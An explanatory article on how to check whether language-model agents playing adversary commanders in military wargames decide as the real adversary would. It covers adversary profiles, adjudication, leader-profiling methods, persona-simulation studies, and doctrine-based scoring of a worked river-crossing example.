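# Checking the decisions of AI agents that play adversary commanders in military wargames

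## What an AI-played commander is and what checking one involves

In a wargame, players take the parts of commanders or political leaders in a real or possible conflict, decide what those people would do, and face the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, test plans and think about wars that have not happened. The players have traditionally been people, but some are now large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write and reason in ordinary language.

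An AI-played commander is an AI agent that receives the game situation and issues a commander's orders. It can play one's own side, but playing the enemy is harder, especially when the agent represents a named state or leader and the game's sponsors hope to learn how that adversary would act. Someone then has to check whether the agent decides as the adversary would. This means checking each decision, because the result of a whole game is poor evidence about the choices made during it.

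### How a wargame works

Most wargames have an umpire and two sides: Blue, one's own, and Red, the adversary. This arrangement goes back to the *Kriegsspiel*, which the Prussian army used to train its staff officers in the nineteenth century (Military Times, 2025).

Wargames are usually played in turns. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (2026), in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe the routine at the US Naval War College. Players write orders for their forces, and adjudicators carry them out, acting as the "competent subordinate commanders" of both Red and Blue. Experts determine the results of any combat, and players receive new information for the next turn. The college's recent Global 21 game ran this way for nine days, twenty hours a day, with more than 700 participants. The decision points, where a commander must choose among courses of action with different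 consequences, matter most to someone checking a player.

Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' orders. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, describes the methods named in naval and military handbooks. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine each result, often with dice. In free adjudication, the umpires decide the result using their professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result and the lead adjudicator may change it. Epstein also discusses the argument of Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, that the adjudicator is the "dominant player" because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees.

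Games also differ in what a player may do. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes quantitative games, in which players choose from a fixed set of moves, from qualitative games, in which players describe their responses in words and any response possible in real life is valid. Computers have played quantitative games for decades but could not play qualitative ones until there were language models.

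### How a language model plays a commander

In an invented example, a language model plays a Red corps commander who has orders to cross a river by nightfall. The lead brigade has lost 30% of its vehicles. The commander can press on, pause for artillery, shift to another crossing site, ask for reinforcements or withdraw. The model orders the pause.

The first of several texts that went into that order is the adversary profile, the instructions and documents that describe whom the agent is playing and how that person or state makes decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) includes the complete profiles from a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models played the leaders of two fictional powers. One leader, "Premier Beta", rose from humble origins through cunning, has a high tolerance for risk and wants to prove that his state is its rival's equal. The profiles also list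 decision style, meaning the stable ways in which a leader differs from others facing the same situation. Beta's is "intuitive with bravado", and his opponent's is "consultative but decisive".

Much shorter profiles can change a game. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, an open-source system for open-ended games, and used it to run a border crisis between two invented countries. Each leader had a "dove" or "hawk" persona, which was a single sentence about goals. Armed conflict followed in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one of each and 14 of 20 with two hawks, though Hogan and Brennen caution against relying heavily on the raw frequencies. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found a similar effect by accident. Their AI-played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute, kept avoiding war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons.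 When they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times. Still, anyone checking the river crossing should read the profile's goals before its character sketch, because the same model may well give different orders if its goal is "cross by nightfall while preserving the corps" rather than just "cross by nightfall".

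Next the agent gets a situation report, which is its only view of the battlefield. Payne's players received the condition of their own forces as percentages, an intelligence estimate of the opponent's, and a statement of which side was stronger in conventional and in nuclear arms. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which also put language models in charge of nations, each agent received a daily briefing on the scenario, the nations and the current state of the game. If the river report gives the vehicle losses but not whether the bridging equipment survived, the model must either ignore the equipment or make an assumption about it. A checker who knows the whole scenario can easily overlook that the agent didn't have this information.

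The game software also adds the agent's memory of earlier turns to the prompt as text. Payne's players saw what the opponent had announced and then done over the last five turns. Serious betrayals stayed in the prompt for longer, losing about 15% of their weight each turn. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a separate model summarized earlier turns. An agent's choice can therefore depend on what a summary kept or dropped, so a checker needs the exact text the agent received, which may differ from the game's full history.

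The agent then chooses an action, either from a menu or in free text. Payne offered a menu of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and showed the models verbal descriptions without the numbers that ranked them. In Snow Globe, the agent answers an open question: "What action or actions do you take in response?" Menus make checking easier because two choices either match or don't, but they exclude any action the designer didn't think of. A checker has to classify free text before comparing it. If the Red commander's order is "Hold the brigade, shell the far bank for an hour, and send engineers to look at the northern site", one reader might classify it as "pause" and another as "shift". The format may also affect behaviour. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and League and Dawson's mostly did not. The two set-ups differed in the goals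 they gave the players and in whether they used a menu, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

The agent normally states its reasons along with its choice. Payne's software had each model assess the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and then decide, and it passed the text of each stage on to the next. The decision consisted of a public signal and a private action, which did not have to agree. Such records are useful, though Payne asks whether the stated reasons shaped the choice or merely accompanied it, and reports signs of both.

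Last, the order goes to adjudication. In Payne's game, both sides' actions were revealed simultaneously, and a set of formulas shifted territory according to how far one side had escalated beyond the other. Snow Globe gives the players' plans to another language model and tells it to weave them into "a cohesive narrative". A third approach sends the order to a physics-based combat simulation.

Hogan and Brennen deliberately left randomness in their models' output, so no two runs of a game come out the same. The pause at the river is only one of the decisions the agent might have made. An agent that pauses in 9 runs out of 10 is a different Red commander from one that pauses in 4 and presses on in 6, but a reader cannot tell which one produced a single transcript.

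### Playing to win and playing the adversary

Automated wargame players are much older than language models. Hogan and Brennen point to the RAND Strategy Assessment System of the 1980s, whose AI players were expert systems, or programs of hand-written rules. More recent work has relied on reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a game repeatedly and training makes it more likely to choose moves that lead to better scores. Such an agent looks for the best move, but an AI-played adversary has to choose the move the real commander would probably make. If the real Red commander would press on across the river and lose half a corps, an agent that shifts to an undefended site plays the game better but misrepresents what Red would do.

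In October 2026 the US Marine Corps announced the "Mindgame" tournament, in which service members and other defence personnel play against an AI opponent in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, the company Strategy Robot built the opponent with techniques from computational game theory, and the Marine Corps promises players an AI that will "actively try to outmaneuver them". The games run on Command Professional Edition, software that Marine Corps University offers for simulating engagements from the end of the Second World War onwards, mainly at the tactical and operational scale. Players use a language model only after the games, to help them review their decisions. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results had appeared by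 early December. A high win rate would be good evidence that the agent is a strong opponent, but not evidence of how any particular navy would fight.

The best-documented effort to have language models play adversary leaders is at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for US defence and intelligence agencies. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes an early trial with two Blue players and one Red, any of whom could be a person or a language model. In October 2025 APL announced the GenWar Lab (for "generative wargaming"), which has three parts. GenWar TTX runs tabletop exercises in which AI agents serve as advisers and adversary leaders. GenWar Sim turns plain-language orders into inputs for AFSIM, a combat simulation framework that the US government owns. APL's *Generative Wargaming* places the creation of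 "personas to model adversary decisions" in GenWar X, the experimental arm.

The same laboratory developed SAGE, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine. In its simplest form, it simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council, with chatbots playing some or all of the participants. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) reports that it can also play foreign governments, adversary leaders and the adjudicator. Parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community had asked for versions of the two tools that could run on secret networks with classified data about adversaries. James Miller, an assistant director of the laboratory, said SAGE "loves to go off the rails" when it plays every part, but argued that even odd outcomes could give a human user something to think about.

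Kevin Mather, who leads the GenWar Lab, said of its AI players that "we won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions", in a Defense News article that Military Times carried. This is not in itself a defect in an AI adversary, since real commanders do not make optimal decisions either. In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, Mather says that how well language models can replicate an adversary is "the much harder question", and that how well they can replicate the American players who imitate that adversary in a Red team is a slightly easier one. The two questions are easy to confuse, but an agent could match American officers playing Red almost perfectly and inherit every mistake they make about the real adversary.

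### Why a sensible outcome does not validate the decisions

Defence modellers use three terms for testing a simulation, and the US Department of Defense (DoD) reissued its rules for all three in 2024. Verification checks whether the software does what its designers specified. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real thing for its intended use, meaning the question or purpose for which people will rely on its output. Accreditation is the official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. For the river crossing, verification would confirm that the 30% loss figure reached the agent and that its order reached the adjudicator unaltered. Validation would assess whether the real commander would have paused.

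A plausible campaign that experts accept does not prove that the agent playing Red is sound, because the agent's errors and the adjudicator's can cancel out. Suppose darkness falls at 20:00, and the real commander would attack at once and be across the river by 19:00. The agent instead pauses for two hours while its artillery fires. The adjudicator overrates the effect of that fire and lets the assault go two hours faster than it should, so Red still crosses by 19:00. A Blue planner who only wanted to know whether Red could cross before dark gets the right answer by luck, but one who wanted to know how long the defenders would have before the assault is misled into expecting two hours that the real enemy would not give them.

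Epstein measured how many changed rulings a total can hide. He took 378 scripted player actions from nine games of an AI-refereed exercise and changed only the adjudicator, keeping the dice rolls fixed. When a panel of four AI judges replaced the rulebook, 40 actions changed between success and failure, but the number of successes moved by just 8 because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. When the same AI judge ruled a second time on the same actions, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16% under free adjudication. The exercise concerned an AI security incident, not a battle, and Epstein did not try to establish which rulings were right. But if a free adjudicator reverses about one ruling in seven on a second look, the success or failure of a Red order in one game is weak evidence of whether the order was good.

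Adjudication can also make different decisions look alike. In Payne's game, threatening the opponent's cities shifted territory no more than threatening its forces, unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon. Someone looking only at the map could not tell which threat a leader had made. Payne also built in accidents. At the nuclear levels, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Snow Globe's AI moderator also changed players' decisions, though unintentionally. Hogan and Brennen report that one of its most common faults was producing narratives that departed from the players' stated plans, usually by inventing new ones.

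Human umpires can also make an AI-played general look better than its orders. An umpire who interprets a vague order as a "competent subordinate commander" would will tend to turn it into a competent movement, and the general gets the credit. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a November 2025 exercise in which an AI agent adjudicated nine turns in under three hours, and officers raised the enemy's lethality where the agent had underestimated its missile salvoes. These corrections made the game more realistic, but they would also have made it harder to judge an AI-played Red's decisions from the results alone. A physics-based simulation gives some protection because it rejects physically impossible orders, such as landing aircraft on the moon, but it will still execute a possible order that the adversary in question would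 never give.

A checker therefore has to record the decision before adjudication. The record needs exact copies of the profile, situation report and memory that the agent received, along with the options, the stated reasons and the order in its original wording. Digital games make this practical. Kelly Diaz, the GenWar Lab's program manager, told Defense News in the same Military Times article that the lab's exercises keep a log that lets analysts trace how players reached their decisions, and that players can go back a turn and try a move again. With such a log, a checker can rerun the Red commander's decision at the river fifty times, with the same losses and hours of daylight, and count how often the commander pauses.

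The count still needs something to be compared with. One option is Red's doctrine, its military's official teaching on how its forces should fight. Another is the record of what Red's commanders did in similar positions. People can also play the same commander, the model can play it without the profile, and specialists on Red can judge the order. These comparisons will not always agree, and how much each matters depends on what the agent was supposed to represent accurately.

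## Deciding what the agent must get right about a named adversary

A checker should write down what will count as accurate before running the agent. Otherwise, the agent's builders can defend almost any order afterwards. For example, Red's doctrine might call for bombardment before an assault crossing, while the Red general is known for boldness. If the agent pauses at the river for artillery, its builders can cite the doctrine, and if it presses on, they can cite the general's reputation. Either defence may be fair, but a checker who accepts both can't count either order as a mistake.

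Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, recommend a similar approach for foreign policy AI in general. The evaluator starts from a bounded task, defines success at it, and states which parts a test can score directly, which need expert judgment, and which nobody can resolve. Much about an adversary can't be resolved, because its preferences are partly private, governments misrepresent them on purpose, and nobody observes what a leader would have done if events had gone differently. For example, if Red never attacks across the river, no one will learn whether its commander would have paused.

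### Doctrine, institutions and individuals

"Red would pause here" can be a statement about an army, a state or a person.

The claim that Red would pause can be a claim about doctrine, meaning that an officer trained in Red's methods would pause. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review of how military simulations represent people, advises modellers to start from doctrine but warns that real forces depart from it, sometimes because they never learned it properly and sometimes to surprise the enemy. Doctrine is also general enough that two commanders can follow it and do different things. An agent that represents doctrine faithfully plays a textbook officer, and the real commander may be better or worse.

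The statement could also be about Red's institutions. The corps commander may not control the heavy artillery. If army headquarters does, the pause depends on whether a superior, who may also be a rival, releases the guns in time. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, because their parts want different things. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that anyone simulating a leader's advisory group has to specify whose views the leader hears and who makes the final decision. SAGE can give each member of a national security council a separate chatbot, but the designer still has to specify these two things.

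The same paper cites an experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then revised their judgements less when they received new information. If that holds for real governments, a single agent playing a whole ruling committee may change its mind too easily.

Finally, the statement could be about one general's decision style. Payne's "intuitive with bravado" is one such claim. It needs evidence about that person. A hundred army exercises would show a lot about how Red trains its officers, but they won't provide that evidence.

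Many adversary profiles mix statements about doctrine, the institution and the individual without labeling them. A checker can mark each sentence as one of the three. If a profile has twelve sentences about the general's temperament and none about who releases the artillery, the model will fill in how the army works from whatever was in its training data.

### Four standards of accuracy

After settling who the agent represents, the checker has to decide how closely the agent's choices must match theirs. Suppose Red's corps commanders, in positions like the one at the river, have paused for artillery in six cases out of ten, pressed on in three and moved to another site in one.

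The least demanding standard is that the real commander would have the means and authority to do what the agent chooses. If shelling has destroyed the bridging equipment, Red cannot shift to the northern site. If only army headquarters can approve a withdrawal, an agent that withdraws without permission fails, but one that requests it passes.

A choice is typical if real commanders in that position commonly make it. Suppose the equipment survived and the agent shifts to the northern site in most of its runs, while only one in ten real commanders did so. Each of the agent's orders is possible, but the choice is not typical.

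An agent that pauses in all fifty runs gives a typical order each time, but its orders are wrong as a set because their frequencies should also match the real enemy's. It should pause in about thirty runs, assault immediately in about fifteen and shift in about five. A Blue staff relying on this agent would never see the immediate assault that the real enemy launches three times in ten.

A frequency is harder to interpret for one named general, who will face this river once. It could describe that general's choices across similar situations or express how unsure an analyst ought to be. The checker should say which meaning is intended, because a direct comparison requires a record of similar situations. The checker also shouldn't assume that a real person is perfectly consistent. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024), a paper on what wargames can teach, argues that the same player may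 decide differently at different times, even in the same phase of an identical scenario.

An agent can make each choice as often as the real commander would and still choose for different reasons. In this example, Red's commanders pause because their doctrine tells them to suppress the defenders first. The agent pauses in thirty runs out of fifty because the brigade has lost 30% of its vehicles. If the losses are reduced to 5%, Red's commanders would mostly still pause, but the agent presses on in forty-five runs. It matched the record only because of the losses in the original situation. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* describes the same difficulty with human players, who can reach identical decisions from quite different mental models. This standard requires the agent to choose for the same reasons as the real commander, which matters most when the game reaches situations the record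 doesn't cover.

An agent can meet a higher one of these standards without meeting those below it. For example, it could weigh artillery, losses and daylight, as Red does, but still choose cautious actions more often than Red would.

### Measuring decision style from a distance

An agent that represents a particular leader needs a profile based on evidence about that leader. Hostile leaders don't take personality tests, so political psychologists work mainly from what leaders say.

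Operational code analysis began with Nathan Leites, who studied the beliefs of Soviet leaders at the RAND Corporation around 1950. In *The "Operational Code"*, George (1967) turned that work into general questions that any political leader must have some view on. Some are philosophical, such as whether politics is mostly conflict or mostly cooperation and how far anyone can control events. Others are about means and ends, such as which tools work, how much risk to accept and when to act. The questions make a decent checklist for an adversary profile, though two analysts can read the same speeches and answer them differently.

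Later researchers counted verbs instead of relying on the analyst's impression. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999) scored speeches by the first President Bush and President Clinton this way in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*. For each verb, a coder notes whether the speaker's own side or someone else is acting, whether the act is cooperative or hostile, and whether it is a word or a deed. The coder then assigns the verb to one of six categories, each with a value: punish (−3), threaten (−2), oppose or resist (−1), appeal or support (+1), promise (+2) and reward (+3).

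One index measures how hostile a leader thinks the world is, using only the verbs that describe what others do. It equals the share of cooperative acts minus the share of hostile ones, so it runs from −1 for a wholly hostile world to +1 for a wholly friendly one.

A speech by Red's president might contain ten such verbs. In it, foreign governments *praised* Red's harvest and *supported* its candidate for a United Nations post (+1 each), *promised* a loan (+2) and *donated* medicine (+3). They also *criticised* its elections and *rejected* its border claim (−1 each), *threatened* sanctions and *warned* of a blockade (−2 each), and *seized* a ship and *bombed* a depot (−3 each). Four acts are cooperative and six are hostile, so the index is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A companion index, which measures optimism about achieving one's political goals, also uses the value of each verb. The values add up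 to −5, or −0.5 per verb, and dividing by 3 to keep the scale between −1 and +1 gives about −0.17.

With only ten verbs, a single coding error can noticeably change the result. If a coder mistook *warned* for friendly advice, the hostility index would rise from −0.2 to zero. Walker and colleagues trained their coders until they agreed on nine out of ten judgements, and used only speeches of at least 1,500 words.

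On the same index, Bush scored +0.42 over twelve speeches and Clinton +0.32 over eight. About 71% of the acts Bush attributed to others were therefore cooperative, compared with 66% for Clinton. Walker and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. The significant differences they report are that Clinton talked more about rewards, Bush talked more about promises, and Clinton varied more between words and deeds.

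A profile writer should check how each index works before turning a score into a character trait. The "risk orientation" index, for instance, measures how far a speaker's own verbs concentrate in a few of the categories. A leader who talks almost entirely about cooperation scores as accepting risk, because others could exploit that leader. Both presidents scored 0.63. A score like that doesn't justify writing "tolerates heavy losses" in the profile of the general at the river.

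Leadership trait analysis, which the political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed, also counts words, but to measure personality. It scores seven traits: belief in one's own ability to control events, need for power, conceptual complexity, self-confidence, concern with the task versus relationships, distrust of others, and bias towards one's own group. For conceptual complexity, a coder compares words that leave room for doubt, such as "possibly", with words that leave none, such as "certainly". A score means little by itself, so analysts compare it with other leaders' scores. Hermann also combines traits. For example, a leader with a strong need for power and a strong belief in personal control will tend to challenge constraints. A checker can test this by ordering the agent to wait.

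Both methods work better for politicians than for soldiers, because a president leaves hundreds of speeches and interviews, while a corps commander may leave only a few articles in a military journal and a speech at a parade.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

Walker and colleagues then checked whether the two presidents' codes matched what the United States did. Using the same six categories, they coded 159 American moves from newspaper reports of Bush's conflicts with Panama and Iraq and Clinton's with Haiti and the Bosnian Serbs. Which president was in office had no effect of its own on how hostile the moves were.

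The two administrations differed in how they reacted to their opponents. In Panama, Bush's moves averaged −5.00 after a cooperative move by the other side and −3.56 after a hostile one, which is not a statistically significant difference. In Haiti, Clinton's moves averaged +0.40 after cooperation and −10.07 after hostility. Walker and colleagues connect Clinton's responsiveness with the more flexible code in his speeches. In Iraq and Bosnia, where the opponents were stronger, neither president's moves depended much on the other side's previous move.

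This is some evidence that a leader's beliefs affect policy, and that they matter more when the state has room to choose. But the comparison uses one lopsided conflict for each president, so Panama and Haiti may differ for reasons unrelated to who was president. Walker and colleagues considered this and found no significant difference in how hostile the four opponents were, though they had no data on relations before each administration began. They were also explaining past behaviour, which is easier than forecasting it.

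In a study of 45 heads of government, Hermann found links between leaders' traits and their governments' foreign policy. These correlations show which kinds of leader tend towards which kinds of policy, but they do not predict a particular leader's next decision.

A style score is better for testing how an agent reacts than for testing a single order. If the profile describes a flexible leader, a checker can run the same decision twice, once after a conciliatory move by Blue and once after a hostile one, and see whether the agent's response changes. An agent that responds the same way to both does not have the style in its profile, even if each response looks reasonable.

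The most familiar of several reasons to distrust the scores is that leaders don't write their own speeches. Walker and colleagues accept this and treat the result as the operational code of the whole administration, which is sensible but means the scores no longer measure the individual leader. Hermann prefers interviews and press conferences, where leaders have less help with their answers, but this only reduces the problem.

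Leaders also lie, and an adversary has more reason than most to hide what it wants. Researchers can sometimes learn what leaders privately believed once archives open. *The political universe of Lyndon B. Johnson and his advisors* (2000), for example, compares the code in Johnson's public statements on Vietnam with his advisors' private code. Nobody except perhaps an intelligence service has that material for a current adversary.

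A leader's beliefs can also change. Walker, Schafer and Young (1998) found that President Carter's view of politics was consistent for three years, then shifted significantly after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. His view of the Soviet Union and his approach to dealing with it changed, but his support for human rights did not. A profile written a month before the invasion would have been accurate until the invasion, then wrong about the Soviet Union, the subject that mattered most. Profiles therefore need a date, and a checker should ask what has happened to the leader since. A wargame's scenario may itself include such a shock, in which case an agent that follows its profile perfectly could be making a mistake.

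### AI versions of named leaders

In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool is part of the agency's work on leader profiles, which analysts build from public and secret information to predict behaviour, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), The Star's reprint of the report. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency got the tool into use. The article mentions no test of whether the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

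The agency may well have run such tests in secret. Published tests are rare across the field. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research papers and found 12 that directly evaluated AI on statecraft. Seven of those used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Pozniak and Sania relied on titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some papers.

Imitating how a leader speaks is easier than imitating how they decide. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) reports that language models with access to individual members' tweets can write new ones that are largely indistinguishable from the originals. That result concerns only style of speech. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, found that a character can represent its persona accurately in interviews and still decide as the model would without a persona. An analyst who finds a virtual prime minister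 convincing in conversation has therefore learned little about what it would do in a crisis.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested how well language models predict the decisions of real, named politicians. The models played 710 members and predicted 27,770 of their votes on 47 proposals. Each model received the member's name, age, country, party and similar details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate, and then voted for, voted against or abstained.

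The best model had a weighted F1 score of 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each kind of vote, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of the real votes that it found. The weighting gives more influence to common kinds of vote. The personas clearly helped, but always guessing "for" would have scored 0.666, because 77% of the real votes were in favour.

The errors are more worrying for someone building a Red leader. The best model almost never predicted an abstention, although 6% of the real votes were abstentions and members often abstain for strategic reasons. It was also least accurate for parties at both ends of the political spectrum. A hostile head of state could easily be further from a model's usual outlook than any of those parties, and the choices Blue most needs to know about may be rare.

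Kreutner and colleagues also removed details from the personas one at a time and found that national party was the strongest predictor of the vote. The test is therefore mainly evidence that models can represent an institution's position, and much weaker evidence that they can represent the individual. A virtual foreign leader might similarly do well by repeating the ruling party's position, but fail when the real leader breaks with it.

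*Twin-2K-500* (2025) suggests how accurate such a copy could be if its subject cooperated fully. Over 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions each, and language models used the answers to predict their responses to further tasks. The predictions were right 71.72% of the time on average. When people were asked the same questions again, their answers did not always match, and the models' accuracy was 87.67% of that match rate. An adversary will not fill in the questionnaire, and people answering a survey are not under the pressure of a war. It would be surprising if a copy of a foreign general, built from speeches and intelligence reports, were more accurate.

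### How the intended use sets the standard

AI-played commanders can still be useful, because many uses do not require an exact copy of anyone. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* lists seven applications of wargames, among them research, training and support to operations, so "for wargaming" is too vague to be an intended use. In *Humans in the Loop*, a US military white paper on social science models, Cabayan, Ehlschlaeger and colleagues (2013) asked whether different phases of planning need different degrees of validation, and for an AI-played commander they plainly do.

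An opponent for training has to make possible choices, and mostly typical ones, or officers will learn to beat an enemy unlike the real one. How often it makes each choice matters much less. Although real commanders launch the immediate assault in three cases out of ten, an instructor may want it in half the games because students most need to practise against it. The agent will usually have to match the adversary's doctrine, or a particular general if the students are preparing to face one.

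When a wargame is used to find options that Blue's planners have overlooked, the agent's choices need only be possible for Red. Typical behaviour is a drawback here, because the planners have already thought of the pause and the immediate assault. If the agent sends engineers to an unguarded railway bridge in one run out of fifty, the planners have a new option to examine, even if Red would never choose it. They still have to check that Red could do it, and they must not report one run in fifty as a 2% chance of it happening.

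Estimating likelihood is much harder. If the staff wants to know how probable an assault before dark is, the agent has to order one as often as Red would. If the situation differs from anything in Red's past, the agent also has to act on the same considerations as Red, because the staff has no record against which to check its decisions. The National Research Council makes a related distinction between models built to give specific advice and simpler ones built to illustrate how something works. The first kind needs a valid representation of everything critical to the situation, and nobody should use the second for specific predictions. A language model playing a general produces detailed orders and reasons in either case, so the staff can't tell from its output which kind it is.

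Problems often start when an agent moves from one use to another. A planning staff may take on a training opponent that instructors like and start counting how often it attacks. The agent is the same, but the evidence that was enough for training doesn't show whether those counts are reliable.

For the river crossing, the written statement could be short. A Blue planning staff wants to know how likely Red is to assault before dark. The agent represents Red's corps commanders in general, because there is too little material on the one now in command. Army headquarters controls the heavy artillery. In fifty runs, the agent should pause about thirty times and press on about fifteen. An accurate agent would rarely pause fewer than 23 times or more than 37 by chance. The agent should still usually pause if losses are lighter, and should press on more often if the far bank is undefended. The statement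 does not cover how the current commander would respond to an offer of surrender, so checks made against it will not cover that either.

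## Checking a decision against doctrine

Doctrine is often the first evidence available about Red, because an army writes down how it intends to fight long before anyone can observe it fighting. A checker chooses the doctrinal sources, turns their passages into tests that an order can pass or fail, and separates binding rules from preferences. The checker then verifies the facts the agent's order relies on, scores the order, and records each departure from doctrine with possible reasons for it. This procedure is good at catching orders that Red could not carry out or that its commander had no authority to give, but it is much worse at choosing among the rest.

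### Choosing the sources

The best source is the material Red's own officers train from, but it may be secret. For example, the USSR Ministry of Defense's *Field Service Regulations of the Armed Forces of the Union of SSR's* (1962), which covers how divisions and regiments fight, was a secret draft. The CIA has since put a translation on its website.

Other texts are easier to get. The NATO Defense College reviewed one Russian work, *The Principles of Victory in Combat*, and found that it has much in common with the US Marine Corps' *Warfighting*, including its teaching on terrain, morale and combined arms (using infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together). This overlap makes checking harder, because an agent that has learned only American doctrine will pass a check based on something both armies teach, such as studying the terrain. The most useful passages are those that prescribe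 something a Blue officer would not do.

Many checkers will use an American manual about the adversary. The U.S. Army's *Russian Tactics* (2024) draws on Russian doctrine, translated literature and observations of recent events. According to its introduction, it covers how Russia would fight under its doctrine, not how Russia is fighting in Ukraine. *How would China fight a war against the US?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a similar limit from the Army's 2021 manual on China, which presents Chinese theory "largely as written" and generally leaves out real-world practice. Both manuals therefore describe the adversary's theory as the U.S. Army interprets it.

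Theory can also describe what an army hopes to become. Hunt's *Implementing Chinese Tactics in Training Events, part 2 Offense* calls flexible command and initiative at lower levels an "aspirational goal" of the Chinese army. A checker who treats that goal as a requirement might fail an agent for behaving as Chinese officers do now.

If the agent's builders pasted the same manual into the adversary profile, a pass mostly shows that the model follows instructions. At least some of the statements should therefore come from a source that isn't in the profile.

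### Turning passages into statements

A usable statement needs a condition, an action, and evidence in the order that the action is included. The U.S. Army manual describes Russia's preferred way of crossing a defended river on the move as a rapid advance to the site, heavy but brief fire on the defenders, a crossing on a wide front, and an immediate attack on the far bank. Readers can't score that passage as a whole, but they could score a statement taken from it, such as "If defenders hold prepared positions on the far bank, the order schedules fire on them before the first vehicle enters the water." Two readers should give the same verdict on that statement. Without the opening condition, an agent would fail for not firing on an undefended bank.

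The check should leave out some doctrinal material, such as distances that are only approximate. The same manual has a diagram of columns splitting up as they approach the enemy, but its writers caution against treating the distances as fixed, so an agent that deploys a few kilometres early has not broken doctrine.

The checker then marks each statement as a binding rule or a preference. Binding rules cover physical limits, supply, and who may order what. The checker can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if a commander ignored the statement. The statement is binding if vehicles would sink, shells would run out, or the commander would have no authority to give the order, and it is a preference if the attack would only become riskier.

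A manual's wording doesn't reliably show which requirements are binding rules and which are preferences. *Russian Tactics* lists seven things that a successful opposed river crossing "requires", including deception, air defence and destructive fire on the defenders. In May 2022 a Russian brigade bridged the Siverskyi Donets river in Ukraine, apparently without any of those three. It lost a battalion, but the battalion did get across, so these three requirements are preferences. The need for some means of crossing, such as bridging, ferries or amphibious vehicles, is a binding rule.

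Rules about authority need similar care. In the manual, an advance guard keeps its task for a set time or until the commander relieves it. A checker who wants to hold a corps commander to the same rule needs a source about corps commanders.

### Checking the facts behind the order

An order can follow doctrine and still require ammunition the force doesn't have. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College game in July 2025 in which a team asked a language model for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, which the players noticed only after thirty minutes of play. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay."

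Ordinary software should do as much of this checking as possible. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*IFPV*, 2026) built a planning system whose rule-based validator tests hard constraints before any action runs. They argue that language models are poorly equipped to judge ranges, ammunition limits and movement from text alone, and may approve physically impossible plans.

Suppose the agent's order to pause at the river has 24 of the corps' guns each firing two rounds a minute for two hours. That takes 5,760 shells. Red has 6,500, so the order is possible, but a third hour would raise the total to 8,640 and make it impossible. If the situation report had wrongly listed 9,000 shells for Red, the three-hour order would still be impossible to carry out, but the fault would lie with the report, not the agent's judgement.

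### Scoring the river crossing

Suppose Red's doctrine yields two binding rules and six preferences for an opposed crossing. The table shows how three possible orders score against them, two to cross and one to pause. Both orders to cross send the brigade over at three points, assign air defence to the crossing site and set an objective beyond the far bank. The order to pause includes a request for army headquarters to release its heavy guns.

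| Statement | Pause for artillery | Press on | Withdraw without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: Red has the equipment and supplies for the order | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rule: the commander has authority to give it | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Preference: fire hits the defenders before the first vehicle enters the water | Pass | Fail | Not scored |
| Preference: the brigade crosses from the march, without halting on the near bank | Fail | Pass | Not scored |
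| Preference: the defenders get no warning of the crossing site | Fail | Pass | Not scored |
| Preference: the brigade crosses at several points at once | Pass | Pass | Not scored |
| Preference: air defence covers the site | Pass | Pass | Not scored |
| Preference: the attack continues beyond the far bank without a halt | Pass | Pass | Not scored |

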